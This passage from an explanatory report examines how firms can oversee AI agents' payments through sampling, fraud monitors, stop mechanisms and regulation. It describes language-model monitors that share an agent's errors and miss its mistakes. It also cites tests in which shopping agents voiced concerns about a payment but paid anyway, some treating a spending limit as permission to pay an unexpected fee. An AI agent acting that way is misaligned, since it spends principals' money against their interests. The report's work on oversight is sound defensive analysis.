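| 100 checks a day | About two weeks, costing about $29,000 | Up to a day or so, costing up to about $100,000 |
| 3,000 checks once a month | About 19 days, costing about $38,000 | About 15 days, costing about $1.5 million |

Daily checks are far better for finding the common fault, which a small sample reveals almost at once, but only slightly better for finding the rare one, which takes thousands of checks on either schedule. At 100 checks a day, the firm would need about 43 days to be 95 per cent sure of finding the rare fault, compared with about 14 days at 300 a day.

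CERT is much too slow to serve as a model. A billing error that began in July 2024 would have first affected the national estimate in November 2026, 28 months later. The hypothetical firm's agents would make about 850 million payments in that time.

### Which payments a firm can still recover

The review also has to come before the right to a refund expires. The time allowed depends on how the agent paid:

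| Payment | What the payer can do after a review | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Dispute goods that never arrived or were not as described | Often about 120 days under card-network rules |
| EU direct debit for an unexpectedly large amount | Reclaim the money through the bank | Eight weeks |
| Unauthorised bank payment in the EU | Claim a refund from the bank promptly after discovering it | 13 months, though a business may have agreed to less |
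| Instant transfer sent by mistake | Ask the bank to request its return, which the payee may refuse | None fixed |
| Stablecoin payment over x402 | Ask the seller for a refund, or sue | None fixed |

A quarterly review would miss the eight-week deadline for claiming refunds on some direct debits. Even a prompt review doesn't help if the agent bought the wrong thing within its authority and the seller delivered what was ordered, because the payer then has no grounds for complaint.

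Claiming back one $2 payment also costs more than the firm would recover. But if a review leads the firm to find 40,000 identical purchases from one seller, it can make a single claim for $80,000 or ask for a credit against its next bill.

Medicare's contractors have an easier job because they know whom they have paid. Providers must enrol before they can bill, and suppliers of medical equipment must also post a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee of money they may owe. A firm could likewise ask its regular sellers for a deposit, but if an agent pays an unfamiliar wallet, the firm may have nobody to ask.

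## Automated monitoring and stop mechanisms

Automated monitoring can catch a bad payment before the money has gone, whereas checking a random sample usually reveals it only afterward. The software uses past payments to estimate how likely a new one is to be bad, so nobody has to write a rule for each fault, as they would with pre-set limits.

### How software scores a payment

If the hypothetical firm's agent tries to buy a $2 credit report, the check might run like this:

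1. The software collects the amount, seller and time, and compares them with the agent's history, such as how much it usually spends and whether it has paid this seller before.
2. A statistical model, trained on past payments that people have labelled good or bad, turns these facts into a score, such as a 3 per cent chance that the payment is bad.
3. The software compares the score with thresholds that the firm has chosen. It might pass payments below 20 per cent, hold those between 20 and 90 per cent for a person, and block the rest. It can also pass a payment and raise an alert.
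4. The firm later records which payments were bad and retrains the model on them.

Card companies have the longest experience with automated monitoring. Davidovic and Tourpe trace it to the 1980s, when American Express automated some of its credit checks with "if–then" rules. Fraudsters changed their methods faster than staff could update the rules, and in the 1990s card companies began to use neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Visa and Mastercard report scoring times in milliseconds, but these are the companies' own claims and come without error rates.

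The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put fraud at about 0.03 per cent of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported that its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 while £722 million got through, so they stopped about two-thirds by value. These figures do not show how many legitimate payments the banks refused.

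### The false-alarm problem

If *p* is the share of payments that are bad, *s* the share of bad payments that the software flags, and *f* the share of good payments that it flags by mistake, then:

*share of alerts that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the hypothetical firm's payments are bad, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the good ones. Each day it would flag 900 of the 1,000 bad payments and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. That makes about 10,900 alerts, of which only 8 per cent are for bad payments.

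Flagged payments therefore have to wait for human review again. If each alert takes 30 seconds to review, the firm needs about 15 reviewers, who cost about $2,700 a day. Even if they recognised every bad payment, they would save only $1,800. If the software blocked all flagged payments instead, the firm would lose 11 good purchases for every bad one it stopped.

The firm can raise the threshold so that the software flags only payments with higher scores. The table is based on the assumption that scores follow the same normal distributions as in the signal-detection model of human reviewers.

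| False-alarm rate | Bad payments flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 50,900 | 2% | 71 |
| 1% | 900 | 10,900 | 8% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 698 | 1,700 | 41% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.01% | 456 | 560 | 82% | 1 |

If a review costs $0.25 and catches 70 per cent of errors, checking an alert on a $2 payment pays for itself only when the alert has at least an 18 per cent chance of being right. This firm would therefore do better with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent than 1 per cent, even though the software would miss about 300 bad payments a day instead of 100. The firm should set a lower threshold for faults that do much more than $2 of harm, such as a payment to a company under sanctions.

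### Reviewing agents instead of payments

For very small payments, Srivastava and Paul (2026) suggest in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that a person examine an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than examining each suspicious payment.

This could work well for the hypothetical firm. Each of its 500 agents makes 2,000 payments a day, so a sound agent would set off about 20 false alarms a day. An agent that got 5 per cent of its payments wrong would set off about 110 alerts and stand out. One that got every payment wrong would set off 1,800. A supervisor could look at the few agents with the most alerts each hour and ignore the rest of the queue.

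But counting alerts by agent doesn't help when a fault is spread evenly across many agents. If the day's 1,000 bad payments came equally from all 500 agents, each agent would have about 22 alerts instead of 20, and nobody would notice. The firm would also need to count alerts by seller, since a dishonest seller might overcharge every agent once.

### Alerts about money laundering

Banks already work through queues of mostly false alerts when they monitor for money laundering. By common industry estimates, more than 90 per cent of alerts are false. The Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or about four for every hundred alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on only about 4 per cent of those reports.

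These figures don't show how many alerts involved a crime, because a bank can combine several alerts in one report and a report is only a suspicion. Software can also flag a small share of good payments even when 90 per cent of its alerts are false. In the hypothetical firm, 92 per cent of alerts are false, but the software flags only 1 per cent of good payments. Because crime is rare, almost any monitoring software will produce more false alerts than true ones unless its false-alarm rate is very low.

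This software is also hard to improve because there is little reliable feedback on whether it classified payments correctly. Cardholders usually report stolen cards within weeks, which gives the model labelled examples. With money laundering, nobody is likely to complain, and the bank may never learn whether it was right. Agentic payments probably fall in between, because a firm may notice a duplicate charge but not a slightly inflated price.

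### What changes when the payer is an agent

Some of the best clues to card fraud come from people's behaviour. A thief may type differently from the cardholder or hold the phone at another angle. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that these signals disappear when an agent pays through a programming interface. FICO sells fraud-scoring software, so it has an interest in saying that banks need something new.

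False alarms may also rise. Chargebacks911, which sells help with payment disputes, warns that merchants will mistake legitimate agents for hostile bots, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose costly blind spot in fraud prevention*. Banks' money-laundering rules have a similar weakness because they are built around human thresholds and routines, according to Payment Expert (2026). Neither warning includes measured error rates.

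Davidovic and Tourpe say that fraud models based on human behaviour "become ineffective" when agents start the payments. That seems too strong for models that also use the amount, the seller and the payer's history. Agents may be easier to profile than people if they do one repetitive job. They also leave new evidence, such as a mandate, a quoted price and a written reason for each purchase. Still, a bank can't assume that a model trained on shoppers will work equally well on a purchasing agent that pays three times a second at night.

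### Tests on simulated agent payments

Two tests from 2026 examine monitoring designed for agents' payments. Both use simulated payments, and there seems to be no published test on live ones.

Srivastava and Paul based their simulation on prices from 1,647 paid services and records of 1,068 real payments, most of them from a single customer. They set the monitoring software's thresholds using only good traffic, then tested the software on 20 kinds of fault. The unit was a session, a series of actions by one agent. The table shows some of the results.

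| What happened in the session | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the same payment request again | 96% |
| A payment exceeded the agent's own limit | 90% |
| The agent split a payment to stay under a limit | 53% |
| The agent made payments unusually fast | 11% |
| Someone substituted a different payee | 6% |
| A genuine seller charged 15–70% too much | 3% |
| Nothing wrong | 6.5% |

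For eight of the 20 faults, the software did no better than chance. Overcharging was hard to detect because about one in seven honest purchases cost over 15 per cent more than the quote. To catch more overcharging, the software would have had to refuse about a fifth of legitimate traffic. Pre-set limits, such as an approved-payee list and a velocity limit, should stop many of the payee and speed faults more cheaply, including some that the software misses.

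The trade-off was also much worse than the normal-distribution model predicts. The software caught 26 per cent of attacks when it flagged 1 per cent of good sessions, and only 69 per cent when it flagged 20 per cent. If the 6.5 per cent rate applied to single payments, the hypothetical firm would get about 65,000 false alarms a day.

The sample was small, so the figure for each fault could be wrong by about 19 percentage points. The researchers work for Gordon AI and were testing their own detectors, though a vendor has little reason to publish such poor results unless they are real.

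Their cost estimates are less useful to other firms. The median payment in their records was 0.7 cents, so a $1 human review cost 143 times as much as the payment. Their break-even payment, around 5 cents, is the size at which monitoring costs as much as the payments are worth. A firm that loses 0.1 per cent of its money to bad payments would need much larger payments before monitoring saved more than it cost.

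The other test gave better results. It comes from *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) by Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express. He assigned about 1.3 million artificial card payments to simulated agents with identities, spending limits and permitted purposes. Before he added the agents, the best of four models caught 95 per cent of fraud, and 67 per cent of its alerts were correct. Another caught 98 per cent, but only 41 per cent of its alerts were correct.

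Those alerts were correct so often partly because nearly 0.6 per cent of the payments were fraudulent. In the hypothetical firm, where 0.1 per cent of payments are bad, only about a quarter of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

Ogunsusi's complete system combines the score with checks of the agent's authority. It held or rejected about 1 per cent of good payments and approved 35 per cent of fraudulent ones. On the hypothetical firm's payments, it would raise about 10,900 alerts a day, the same number as in the worked example, but only 6 per cent of them would be for fraudulent payments.

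The system rejected every simulated payment outside an agent's permitted scope, as a fixed rule should. It approved 27 per cent of payments from legitimate agents that an attacker had taken over. These agents are harder to detect because they have valid credentials and can stay within their limits, so only a change in their behaviour reveals the attack.

### When the monitor shares the agent's mistakes

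A firm can't easily tell from statistical scores whether a purchase matches a request written in plain English, so it might have a second language model compare the two. This helps only if the second model doesn't misread the request in the same way as the first.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

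The effect on monitoring could be large. If an agent and its monitor each get a share *e* of decisions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

*chance that the monitor misses an agent's mistake = e + r × (1 − e)*

If the agent and the monitor each make errors 8 per cent of the time, the monitor would miss 8 per cent of the agent's mistakes when their errors are unrelated, but about 60 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

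A monitor that is very different from the agent shares fewer of its errors but raises more false alarms. In the same experiment, smaller, openly available models were right only 66 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same kind of calculation, such a monitor would miss about 45 per cent of a leading model's mistakes, fewer than another leading model would. It would also flag about a third of the agent's good decisions, which would make it useless for checking a million payments a day.

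These percentages come from judging pairs of answers, so they may not apply to checking purchases, but the same pattern appears in other studies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The overlap was greater among models from the same company and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judges made related errors.

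However, models don't always fail together. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested shopping agents on simulated fraudulent websites. In 105 of its tasks, agents built on different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions about whether to go ahead.

Where possible, a firm should check purchases against records rather than rely on another model's opinion. For example, software can detect that an agent bought a report on the wrong company by comparing the company number on the report with the one on the purchase request. This check doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the request, but it fails if the record is wrong.

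A monitor also needs access to both the agent's reasoning and the payment. Srivastava and Paul gave a language model only the agents' stated reasons, and it caught just 5 per cent of the cases in which the payment did not match those reasons.

### Where a stop can act

Once monitoring has found a serious fault, something has to stop the payments, and an agent's own doubts are not enough. In *ScamWorld*, agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23 per cent). Agents that were deceived despite their concerns usually cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. A firm could use software to hold any payment the agent has expressed a concern about.

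A stop mechanism can act in several places:

| Where it acts | Who can usually trigger it | Payments under way |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The firm that runs it or its supplier | Payments it has already signed can still go through |
| The wallet's signing software | The principal or monitoring software | No new signatures, but earlier ones remain usable until they expire |
| The card or bank account | The customer, card issuer or bank | Merchants can usually still collect charges already approved |
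| The stablecoin | The token's issuer, if it can freeze addresses | Completed transfers stand |
| The payment system | Its operator or a public authority | Final payments stand |

A firm can shut down an agent that gets stuck in a loop, but that doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's key. To stop the thief, the firm has to prevent the wallet from signing or move the remaining money elsewhere.

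Software can trigger a stop within a fraction of a second, much faster than a person can. How quickly the stop takes effect also depends on how many payments are already under way. If the hypothetical firm pays over x402, about a dozen payments worth $23 in total are in progress at any moment, so a stop at the wallet takes effect almost at once. If it pays by card, one to three business days of purchases, worth roughly $2 million to $6 million, may be awaiting settlement, and the firm would have to ask merchants to cancel the bad ones.

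A sudden stop can also leave tasks half finished. An agent might have paid for a flight but not for the hotel, or ordered parts without arranging delivery. The firm therefore needs a list of open tasks as well as a list of payments.

### Graduated and distributed stops

Davidovic and Tourpe argue for stop mechanisms because nobody may be able to reverse a payment once it is final. They note that kill switches in algorithmic trading usually rely on regulated intermediaries and central control, which may be missing when an agent works across several platforms.

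A badly designed stop brings its own dangers. It can become a single point of failure, and anyone who gains unauthorised access to it can halt a firm's payments. One stop may also set off others. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore recommend placing stops throughout the payment chain, under distributed control, with graduated responses and a record of who may use them and who has done so. The hypothetical firm could respond in this order:

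1. Slow the suspicious agent to one payment a minute.
2. Block its payments to new sellers.
3. Suspend the agent.
4. Suspend every agent that runs on the same software version.
5. Stop all the firm's wallets.

Suspending one agent delays about 83 purchases an hour, worth $167, while stopping all of them delays about 41,700, worth $83,000. If software tests each agent once an hour and wrongly suspends it 0.1 per cent of the time, it causes about 12 wrongful suspensions a day. A single hourly test of the whole firm with the same error rate would wrongly halt all purchasing about once every six weeks. The average value delayed is the same, but a firm can cope with a dozen idle agents far more easily than with a complete halt.

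It makes sense to let software or any supervisor suspend a single agent immediately, because a mistaken suspension does little harm. Stopping all agents needs tighter control, but requiring two people to approve it would leave the firm exposed for longer. A firm could let one authorised person stop all agents and require a second to approve the restart.

If agents queue their purchases during an hour-long halt, about 41,700 payments may go out at once when the system restarts. This surge could look like a runaway fault and trigger the stop again, so the firm should release the queue slowly and cancel purchases it no longer needs.

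### Stops that reach beyond one firm

The hypothetical firm could stop its own wallets with little effect on anyone but its suppliers, but stopping a bank or shared payment service could affect many more people and firms. According to the Bank of England's minutes, some members of its AI Consortium asked whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions. They gave the example of a switch that shuts off one system but also impedes payments across the financial system. This could happen because banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones.

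Members of one workshop thought that predefined circuit breakers might suit some higher-risk uses of AI. Another member suggested that firms may need to monitor the individual components of a system in real time, because errors in its outputs could become hard to detect. A firm that knows which component has failed may not need to stop the others. These are members' views, not the Bank's policy.

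In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton proposes controlling agents through their access to payments. Denton works in the Bank's payments operations division but was writing for its staff blog in a personal capacity. An AI agent may run on computers in several countries, so there may be no single machine to switch off. But it needs money to buy computing power or hire people, and most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies. Withdrawing an agent's access to these firms could act as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

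The proposal extends methods that governments already use to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Denton suggests registering wallets that agents control, limiting what those wallets may buy and how much they may spend, and escalating unusual payments. Authorities could also prepare powers to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. People would keep their freedom over their own money, and regulators could relax the controls on agents if the fears proved exaggerated.

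The difficulty is identifying the agents. If someone gives an agent an ordinary card number, the bank may not know that an agent is paying, and blocking the card would also cut off its owner. An agent could also avoid banks and card networks by using cryptocurrency. Denton argues that most economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system, and that exchanges can block conversions between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. But an agent that both earns and spends stablecoins doesn't need to convert them. The stablecoin's issuer might still be able to freeze the agent's wallet, but only after someone had identified the wallet.

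## What regulators and live trials say would count as oversight

Regulators who have commented on AI agents generally don't expect a person to approve every payment. They describe oversight as people setting limits beforehand, stepping in when something goes wrong and answering for the results. But most of what they have published on agents consists of speeches, recommendations and consultation questions, which don't bind firms. The rules that do bind British financial firms, such as senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps, were written before AI agents existed.

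### Approval for some payments, but not all

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a human in the loop for everything that agents do. She was talking about both payments and trading in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June. She suggested instead that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", but didn't say what they should contain.

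She listed problems with payments that regulators and the industry still have to solve. Users need a secure way to authorise an agent to make many payments. Someone has to settle disputes and decide who pays for mistakes. AI companies and payment systems may also develop protocols that don't work together. She was more specific about trading and raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would halt a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

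Breeden's remark doesn't rule out having people approve some payments. Davidovic and Tourpe, whose IMF note gives their own views and not the IMF's, say that human approval or intervention "should be required for high-risk or high-value transactions". They suggest requiring a person to approve payments above a certain amount, giving supervisors dashboards that show what agents have decided, and providing a manual override. They don't name an amount. In a footnote, they add that human involvement isn't sufficient on its own.

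A high-risk payment can be small, so a firm needs more than an amount threshold. Suppose two of the hypothetical firm's 500 sellers change their bank details in the same week. Each receives about 2,000 payments a day, so reviewing every payment to them would take about 33 hours a day at 30 seconds each. A person could instead telephone each seller once to confirm the new details, approve the change that made the payments risky, and let the payments continue.

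Singapore takes a similar approach in its government's 2026 model governance framework for agentic AI, which Davidovic and Tourpe summarise. Under the framework, organisations should assess the risks before they deploy an agent, limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints where a person must give approval. They should also apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and teach users about their responsibilities. For a purchasing agent, a checkpoint might be the first order from a new seller or a year-long contract.

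That framework is guidance for organisations in general. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, consulted in November 2025 on separate guidelines for managing AI risks, including those from agents. It proposed that boards and senior managers oversee these risks, and that firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and match controls to the risk of each use. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm.

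The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act without human validation. It suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track what agents do. The report created no new duties and wasn't about payments. ESMA's February briefing, the nearest European equivalent, is also non-binding and covers trading algorithms.

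### Five roles for a person

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the FCA, wrote the review at the request of the FCA's board and drew on 140 written submissions. His recommendations don't bind firms, and the FCA can reject them. The table applies his roles to the purchase of a $2 credit report and adds his view of how well the Senior Managers Regime, Britain's system for holding named executives accountable, works in each case.

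| Person's role | Buying the credit report | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An employee asks the AI what the report covers, then buys it | Effectively |
| Collaborator | The employee and the AI compare sellers together | Effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a seller after asking for preferences, and the employee decides | Effectively, if people challenge the AI where needed |
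| Approver | The AI prepares the purchase, and the employee authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI buys within agreed limits, and the employee monitors the results | Firms may struggle to show meaningful human control |

The last two roles don't correspond exactly to per-payment approval and live supervision. Mills's approver authorises "key steps", which could mean each payment or only the plan. His observer monitors outcomes, possibly after the event, so a firm could call its staff observers even if nobody watches payments overnight or at weekends.

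Mills also warns that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on the AI. This is consistent with the experiments on human supervisors. He wants firms to decide where they need human approval, what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges to the AI, based on the risk and whether the action is reversible.

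### Payment rules that assume a human approver

An annex to the review says that the payments rulebook "was written with a human approver (not AI agents) in mind". Usually, a customer starts a payment, the firm authenticates the customer, and the payment goes ahead. Open banking, which lets authorised companies start payments from a customer's bank account, also relies on a person clicking "approve". Customers can already limit and revoke this consent, but Mills thinks it still can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks.

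He says the firm needs to show that each action by such an agent falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". A record of a customer's click in March doesn't prove that the mandate still applied in June, that the customer hadn't revoked it or that the purchase was within its limits. The bank would have to check all of this at the time of payment and record the result.

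Britain has no standard way to do this across financial services. It also has no register of the companies that operate AI agents, so a bank may be unable to tell a real agent from an impostor. Mills expects a bank that can't tell who would bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm every step. Banks trying to protect themselves could therefore make per-payment approval common even if no law required it.

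Third, he recommends that the FCA explain how existing rules apply and monitor how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles. Firms would have to show that they monitor their systems, keep testing them after launch, detect behaviour outside expected bounds and respond to it.

Mills's fifth recommendation is a framework for agents in finance. An agent would need valid instructions, a link to the identity of the person it acts for, and a verifiable mandate that has limits and can be revoked. The FCA would also clarify who is accountable and set standards for the evidence firms keep. Mills prefers to develop these standards through Open Finance, the FCA's project for sharing customers' financial data, but acknowledges that people may adopt agents before that project is ready.

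Neither recommendation requires a person to approve each payment or specifies how many payments one person can reasonably oversee. The FCA would have to address that question if it wanted the framework to cover agents that pay several times a second.

### What senior managers have to do

The Senior Managers Regime binds the firms it covers, mainly banks, insurers and investment firms. The firm assigns responsibility for each important area to a named person, whom the regulator must approve for the job. A formal statement sets out what that person is responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against the manager if it shows that they didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in their position.

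This duty doesn't require the manager to watch payments. Suppose a bank offers its customers a purchasing agent, and the agent gets stuck in a loop and buys the same report 40,000 times. Investigators would look at what the responsible manager did beforehand. The manager would have a good defence if they had approved enforced limits, seen test results and given trained staff the authority to stop the agent. The defence would be much weaker if the bank had responded to an earlier, smaller incident by fixing one system without checking whether others could fail in similar ways, as happened at Knight Capital. A manager who had relied on tired staff to approve every purchase might have a weaker defence than one who had paid for a velocity limit.

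Mills reports that no firm argued for changing this model of accountability, but firms want clearer guidance on which steps are reasonable. The uncertainty is greatest when the bank uses another company's AI model. The manager remains accountable even though the supplier can change how the model behaves. The manager could reasonably ask the supplier for notice of changes, rerun the bank's tests after each one and keep a way to switch the agent off without the supplier's help.

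Many payment firms are outside the Senior Managers Regime. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 firms authorised or registered under Britain's payment and electronic-money regulations. Those regulations require managers to be fit and proper, but generally don't impose the regime. The government asks whether making senior managers in this sector more accountable would help manage financial crime. The consultation doesn't link this question to AI agents, although any new duty could apply to a manager whose firm carries out agents' payments.

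The hypothetical firm would also be outside the regime, because it only buys supplies for itself. Its directors have general duties under company law, but no financial regulator approves the person in charge of its agents. The firm could still choose to appoint a named person to answer for the agents.

### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty is a binding rule that requires British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and the support they receive. For payment services, it protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a bank wouldn't owe this duty to a firm that spends $2 million a day.

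Consider a bank whose agent renews a family's subscriptions and switches to cheaper ones, spending up to £100 a month. The bank would have to:

- design the agent for the customers who will use it, with sensible default limits;
- make sure that they get fair value, so the agent shouldn't favour an expensive seller because it pays the bank a commission;
- explain what the agent may do in terms they can understand;
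- let them stop it or reach a person without unreasonable difficulty.

The Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. An agent could foreseeably renew a subscription twice, so a bank that didn't check for duplicates would find it hard to defend itself.

Mills thinks the Duty works well when AI helps a person decide, but becomes harder to apply when an agent makes thousands of small decisions. The customer may have consented only once, months earlier, and may lose money before noticing a problem. The bank could reduce this risk by asking customers to review the agent's purchases and renew its mandate every three months. Each customer would then make four decisions a year instead of approving every subscription payment.

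Sampling can help the bank show that customers are getting good outcomes. Payment records show whether the agent kept within its limits, but not whether the customer wanted what it bought. The bank could ask 300 randomly chosen customers whether they had wanted all of the agent's recent purchases. If all 300 said yes, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of customers had received something unwanted, assuming they remembered correctly. Satisfied customers may be more likely to reply, so the bank would also have to follow up those who didn't.

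A customer who uses a general-purpose assistant from an AI company may have less protection, because the Duty applies to the bank that carries out the payment but may not apply to the AI company. Mills recommends that the FCA start by reviewing how people use these assistants for their finances and whether the boundary of regulation needs to change.

### Britain's plans for new payment rules

The UK government's consultation opened on 14 July 2026 and, according to A&O Shearman, closed on 6 October. The government says the current payment regulations "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI" and asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need to change. It doesn't ask how many payments a person should oversee or when someone must be able to stop an agent.

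Some other proposals could matter as much to agents. The government has already committed to revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. Those regulations come closer than any other British payment rule to requiring a person to confirm each payment. Weakening them would make agentic payments easier but also remove a check that at least shows customers the amount and payee.

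The government also wants to create a right for variable recurring payments, in which the amount can change from one payment to the next. A payment company could lodge a mandate for a series of payments with the customer's bank. If the bank knew the mandate's limits, it could refuse payments outside them even when the agent's software had failed. The government doesn't promise this check in its consultation, but it would be a useful addition.

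The government intends to bring stablecoins from authorised British issuers into the payment rules, and might include those from countries whose regulation it recognises as equivalent. Until it does, transfers of a dollar stablecoin from an American issuer would stay outside the rules. A British firm whose agents pay with such a coin over x402 might therefore benefit little from the reforms.

On the same day, the government published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which recommends a "trust framework" for agentic payments. Pinsent Masons attributes the plan to the Treasury and says it rates the framework a high priority. Linklaters describes it more precisely as an independent report that the Treasury has welcomed. The UK government (2026) has accepted the recommendations addressed to it, so the framework is now an official aim but not yet a set of rules.

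The public and private sectors would develop the framework together. It would cover legal liability, "Know Your Agent" identity checks and ways for machines to authenticate each other. These measures respond to concerns reported in the plan, where firms say they are unsure about accountability and consent and fear fraud in automated payments. But the measures mostly establish who is paying and who bears a loss. To cover oversight too, the framework would need to include limits, monitoring and the power to stop an agent.

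### Two live trials

GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a trial in which a person confirmed the arrangement. GoCardless joined the FCA's AI Live Testing programme in April 2026 as the only payment provider in a group of eight firms. The programme lets firms try AI products with real customers while the regulator gives support and feedback.

GoCardless built an agent that sets up Direct Debits inside a chat window, and in September it began using the agent with Trussell, a British anti-poverty charity. A donor asks the agent how the charity uses its money, chooses a regular donation and confirms it in a GoCardless checkout within the chat. The bank then collects the money as it would for any other Direct Debit. GoCardless calls this the UK's first live agentic payment between bank accounts.

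In Mills's terms, the donor is an approver. They approve the mandate once and don't have to approve each month's donation, but the amount and schedule are fixed and they can cancel at any time. The agent makes no further decisions after the donor confirms. The trial therefore tests whether people can set up a mandate through a conversation, and provides little evidence about how to oversee an agent that later chooses what to buy.

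GoCardless says the trial validated its belief that bank payments suit agents better than cards. The company sells bank payments, and its account doesn't compare them with cards or give the number of donations or the error rate. Its more useful finding is that designers couldn't script the conversation in advance, because the agent didn't always respond the same way. They had to test the agent with real payments and adjust it, for instance to guide donors back when they changed the subject. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation of the group in the first quarter of 2027.

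The other trial came closer to a payment by an independent agent. In March 2026 the Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard announced that, in a controlled test, an AI agent had carried out a payment from start to finish on the bank's live systems, within preset limits and permissions. An agent with such permissions doesn't need a person to confirm the payment at the end, although staff may well have been watching. The test showed that a bank and a card network could process such a payment. Mastercard has since picked Britain for the first European launch of its tools for agentic payments, according to techUK, a technology trade association.

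Neither trial tested high volume. The Santander announcement concerned a single payment. GoCardless could sign up thousands of donors without facing the hypothetical firm's problem, because each donor would confirm one arrangement. Oversight becomes difficult when a few people are responsible for many payments.

Mills gives a much larger figure from China, where the payment service Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions for 100 million users in one week of February 2026. That is about 17 million a day, but only 1.2 per user over the week. Each user could easily have approved their own, though Mills doesn't say whether they did. The figure shows that a payment system can process agentic payments in large numbers, but it doesn't show that one firm can supervise them.

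A trial of high-volume oversight needn't cost much, because the payments can be tiny. The study of x402 settlements on Base implies network fees of about 0.26 cents each, so a million payments of 0.1 cents would cost about $3,600, including fees. The firm running the trial could keep the $1,000 of payments by sending them to its own wallets. Staff time would probably cost more than the payments. Testers could plant faulty payments among them and measure how many the staff and software caught, how long they took to stop the agents and how many good payments they blocked.

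### Which measures meet which duties

Laws and official statements call for several kinds of oversight, and no single measure provides them all. The table lists five duties a firm might have.

| Duty | Measures that fit best | What a named person has to do | Records that would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent bad payments | Enforced limits, with human approval for the riskiest payments | Approve the limits and any exceptions | Dated versions of each limit, and the payments it refused |
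| Intervene when something goes wrong | A stop mechanism, with alerts to staff on call | Decide whether to stop or restart the agents | Times of alerts and stops, and results of drills |
| Detect faults | Automated monitoring, with random sampling of what it passes | Review the results and order repairs | Alerts, samples and the share of planted faults caught |
| Explain a payment | Complete logs | Answer questions and reconsider disputed decisions | The mandate, request, quoted price and result of each check |
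| Answer for the outcome | No software can do this | Accept responsibility before anything goes wrong | A statement of responsibilities, and the decisions the person made |

If software enforces them, limits fit the duty to prevent faults. Sampling usually comes too late to do so, and a firm that relied only on sampling could show that it had looked for faults, but not that it had tried to prevent them.

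The duty to intervene is the hardest to assess. If the law requires only that someone be able to stop an agent, a person on call with a reliable alert may be enough. If it requires real-time monitoring, as the EU's trading rules do, someone has to be on duty whenever the system runs. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves some doubt about which of these a high-risk payment agent would need. Either way, the firm should run a drill to time how long staff take to stop the agents after an alert. If they take eight minutes, a fault at the normal rate of payment would cost the hypothetical firm about $11,000.

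Explaining payments is much easier at high volume than approving them. If the log entry for each payment is two kilobytes, the firm will produce two gigabytes a day. Six months of entries, the minimum under the AI Act for deployers of high-risk systems, would come to about 360 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The entries have to record what the software checked at the time, because an explanation the agent writes afterwards may be plausible but wrong. A person also needs to be available to reconsider decisions on request, as data-protection rules sometimes require.

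Someone still has to answer for the outcome. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute them. Naming a person is useful only if that person controls the budget, the limits and the staff. A junior employee named on a form who can't switch the agents off would not fulfil the duty to intervene, or meaningfully fulfil the duty to answer for the result.

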